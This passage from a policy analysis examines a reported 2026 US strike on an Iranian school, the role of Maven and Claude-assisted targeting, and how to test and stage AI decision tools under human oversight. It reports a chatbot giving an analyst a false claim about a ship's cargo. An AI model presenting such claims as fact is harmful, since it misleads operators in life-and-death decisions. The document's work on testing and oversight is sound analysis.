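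The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The New York Times (2026) describes a narrower role for Claude, which worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but didn't directly create targets.

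On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Just Security puts it at 165 or more. The site had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards base. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut it off from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

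A preliminary American military inquiry concluded that US forces were likely responsible for the school strike in Iran, Just Security reports. President Trump told reporters in the summer, "I don't think it was us," according to AP (2026). In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

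The explanation of how it happened rests on weaker evidence. As Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, points out, some details come only from officials who spoke to journalists about an unpublished investigation. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises the fullest account, from Bloomberg. By that account:

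- American databases still listed the site as a military facility.
- An analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.
- Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.
- Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why they thought it would.
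- Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any such team reviewed the site.

Three sources also told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software was at fault and that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause and blamed ordinary human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same conclusion from its own sources, and noted that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target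 unless they compared new satellite images with old ones.

These accounts all trace the error to old information that people had failed to correct. They differ over whether trust in Maven, or the speed it made possible, removed a check that would have caught it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) takes the middle position that AI carried the faulty intelligence into decisions quickly and left fewer chances to verify it, but did not necessarily create it.

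If Bloomberg's sources are right, users relied on Maven to notice outdated records, while its maker, Palantir, considered that the government's job. A trial of the users and software together could have exposed this gap, which no test of Maven's accuracy at recognising objects would have revealed. Testers could have planted a few records of bases that had since become schools or clinics among ordinary targets, given users the deadline of a real opening day, and counted how many of the planted records reached the final list. After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some. This suggests the check was technically possible, though hindsight makes it seem more obvious than it was.

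One known mistake among 1,000 targets isn't enough to calculate Maven's error rate, because nobody has published a check of the other 999. It's also unclear whether staff working without AI would have spared the school. They would have had the same database, though perhaps more time to question it. The public record doesn't show how much testing Maven had gone through with its users before the war.

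Other public evidence about Maven's accuracy is thin. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024 showed that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, against 84% for human analysts, and under 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old and describe image recognition, not the decisions of staff who use the system. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early use in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. Many other things can change during a military campaign, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the software.

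### Release in stages

A ministry can gradually increase a tool's influence on decisions, requiring more evidence before each increase, instead of either banning the tool or depending on it.

| Stage | How people use the tool | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | It makes forecasts beside current practice, and no decision-maker sees them | It beats the baseline on held-out cases within the operating conditions |
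| One source among several | Analysts form their own view, then see the tool's | False alarms stay within the limit in silent running, and a joint trial shows no loss for analysts |
| A person checks each output | The tool's output is the starting point, and a checker accepts or rejects it | Checkers catch a stated share of planted errors at the real workload |
| Wider use | More countries, more users or weightier decisions | Fresh tests for each new country or use |

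Silent running can test things that an archive can't, such as whether reports arrive on time and how often the detector flags a month in practice. It also produces forecasts that nobody can have influenced. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, a year of silent running in 40 countries would produce about ten false alarms in about 456 quiet months. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate would then be 3.7%, still above the ministry's 3%. Even this easier question may therefore take more than a year to answer, unless the testers combine the new results with the old ones.

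Using the tool as one source among several works only if the other sources are independent of it. If an analyst can't trace a claim to a report that exists without the AI, the AI is the only source. Torpey describes a separate episode in which a chatbot gave a special operations analyst the false claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship.

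The benefit of having a person check each output depends on how many errors the checker catches, and it is often smaller than it sounds. Of the tool's 120 alarms in the original test, 48 were false. A checker who rejects 80% of the false alarms and wrongly rejects 10% of the true ones passes about 10 false and 65 true, so 87% of the remaining alarms are correct. A hurried checker who rejects only 30% of the false alarms, and still 10% of the true ones, passes about 34 false alarms. The share that is correct then drops to 66%, only slightly better than the 60% with no checker. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

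The people who use a system need testing too. CSET recommends training operators in the system's limits, examining those involved in lethal operations, and certifying whole units at regular intervals. In the ministry, that would mean repeating the test with planted errors whenever many of the analysts are new.

Military organisations have sometimes adopted AI in stages. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test "did not go especially well", according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026). By 2022, Maven was central to the corps' targeting. NATO declared its version fully operational in August 2026 after extensive testing, and about 550 staff had used it in exercises, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026).

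### When to step back and test again

The ministry should decide in advance what would make it return the tool to an earlier stage. By the time something goes wrong, people will depend on the tool and have reasons to explain the problem away.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model, or the ministry changes the harness or the news supplier | Return to silent running until the new combination has repeated the tests |
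| Five or more errors in one month | Investigate, and meanwhile use the alarms only as prompts for review |
| The detector flags eight or more of the month's 40 cases, when three is usual | Treat the whole domain as changed |
| An army takes on a new role, or a government plants reports | Mark that country's answers as untested |
| Checkers miss more than half of the planted errors | Cut their workload or go back a stage |
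| A serious error of a kind that no test covered | Suspend that use, record the incident and add the case to the tests |

Model updates are the most common of these events and the easiest to overlook, because the new version usually scores higher. Suppose an update changes 60 of the tool's 2,400 answers, correcting 35 errors and introducing 25. Accuracy rises from 96% to 96.4%. But if five of the new errors are crises that the old version caught, the number of crises caught falls from 14 to 9. Testers should therefore run both versions on the same cases and read every answer that changed.

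The last row of the table depends on people looking for errors. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. CSET recommends that each military unit have an officer who records AI failures and user mistakes, as units already do for accidents.

### The decision on the crisis-warning tool

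The earlier tests and the invented trial give the ministry enough to decide.

| Question | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool warn of new crises? | It caught 14 of 24. Its true rate could be as low as 40%, and the claim requires 50% | Claim not supported |
| Are false alarms rare enough? | 2.1% of quiet months, with an upper limit of 2.7% to 3.2% against a permitted 3% | Measure again in silent running |
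| Can it say whether a crisis will continue? | Repeating last month's answer does better | Use the simple rule |
| Does it work in unfamiliar regions? | It caught 30% of violent months, and 76% of alarms were false | No use outside the 40 countries |
| Is there a useful error bound if conditions change? | 12% to 14% under mild assumptions, and none under deception | Withdraw it when the listed conditions change |
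| Can it detect unfamiliar months? | About 32 flags a year, nine of them correct | Analysts review every flag |
| Does it help analysts? | They catch 64% of violent months with it and 60% without, but 52% in unfamiliar regions | Promising in the 40 countries only |

Based on these results, the ministry should allow silent running in the 40 countries for 2027, but no other use yet. No embassy should feel reassured when the tool reports nothing.

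If the tool keeps catching 60% of new crises, the ministry would need a record of about 80 crises to show that the true detection rate is above 50%. At five crises a year, that would take another 11 years. The ministry could instead make a weaker claim for a less risky use. If false alarms stay within the limit, the tool could become one source among several, under the rule that analysts may raise their estimates because of it but never lower them. The ministry would then need to claim only that the tool's alarms are worth a day's review. A false alarm wastes that day, and a miss leaves the analysts no worse off than they would be without the tool, provided that they still do their own work first.

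### What official rules require

American law defines operational testing as field testing under realistic combat conditions to find out whether typical military users can use a system effectively, so it already covers people and equipment together. The Defense Department's manual DoDM 5000.101, issued in December 2024, extends operational and live-fire testing to AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

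The Defense Department's capacity to enforce such rules has since shrunk. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, arguing that the office duplicated other work. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department's AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board in January 2026, which can waive testing requirements that don't come from statute. Requirements that come only from a departmental manual therefore now apply to a programme unless the board waives them.

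The January strategy also requires the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated the one-month target and made assurance one of its four pillars, but did not assign the work to an office or fund it. In a month of silent running, the ministry would collect 40 forecasts but see, on average, fewer than one new crisis. Under such a deadline, nearly all the evidence about a new model has to come from past cases that the testers prepared in advance.

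Britain's directive on military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI from planning to retirement, in offices as well as weapons, and makes named senior officers responsible for its use. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy for systems, so each project has to write and defend its own claim.

The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. For uses that it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the supplier must state the accuracy figures in the instructions. Article 14 requires human oversight and mentions automation bias. A substantially modified system must be assessed again for compliance. These duties were due to apply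 from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. A supplier should check which date applies to its product. The Act doesn't list crisis forecasting for a foreign ministry as high-risk, so these standards would probably be voluntary for the ministry.

### The dispute over delay

A CSET paper recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what circumstances a system may be used before they authorise it. Kuntz argues that no one can responsibly approve AI for sensitive uses, such as a network that finds targets and fires on them, without confident predictions of its effects. General principles such as "responsible" and "reliable" don't provide those predictions.

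Kuntz also makes one of the strongest cases for hurrying. China and Russia can now threaten the ships, ports and airfields that American forces would need to reach a distant war. If an invading army started about 100 miles from a border, roughly the width of the Taiwan Strait, and the defenders had few troops on the other side, heavy forces couldn't arrive in time. A network that identifies the advancing vehicles and assigns a missile to each might be the only way to stop them, and without one, the invasion may be harder to deter. Kuntz proposes speeding up the testing as well as the building. Selected commanders would spend two to four years trying new methods in carefully measured wargames, while competing teams developed ways to predict accuracy.

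According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the Pentagon believes it needs the most capable AI, without the supplier's restrictions, to stay ahead of competitors.

Others stress the drawbacks of the methods that AI would replace. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall two grave American and NATO errors, the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. They also report that 20 people using Maven did targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003, and they want similar tools in command centres during real operations, so that users and engineers can learn from them. Probasco also co-wrote CSET's advice on setting conditions before use, so the two positions are compatible. *Beyond Targeting* proposes using such tools for ammunition supply and for planning air sorties. Supply, at least, is a fairly well-understood task in which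 mistakes soon become visible.

The evidence for speed mostly measures how much work gets done. Twenty people doing the work of 2,000 saves a lot of labour, but it doesn't show that they chose better targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly warned that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, and the war was still going on in November.

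Rushing can also be self-defeating. Kane and Chaudhry, who welcome the removal of many old barriers, argue that operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has established how it fails, and then work around it.

The harm from a delay depends on how much the tool improves on current practice and how often it is needed. In three months, the ministry can expect 1.25 new crises. If the tool raises the share that analysts catch from 60% to 64%, waiting three months leads to an average of 0.05 more missed crises, or one more for every 20 such delays. That is a small loss to accept in order to find out whether the tool misleads analysts.

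Israel's Iron Dome, which launches interceptors automatically at incoming rockets, is at the other extreme. It has reportedly stopped about 90% of the missiles fired at the areas it covers, with perhaps 15 seconds to act, so if it had been fielded later, people would have died in almost every rocket attack during the delay. But engineers can test such a system quickly, because rockets obey physical laws and arrive in large numbers, and everyone can see whether an interception worked. It is much harder to decide whether to field Kuntz's theatre-wide network, because a country without it might lose a war, and no peacetime trial can show how it would perform against an enemy who has prepared for it.
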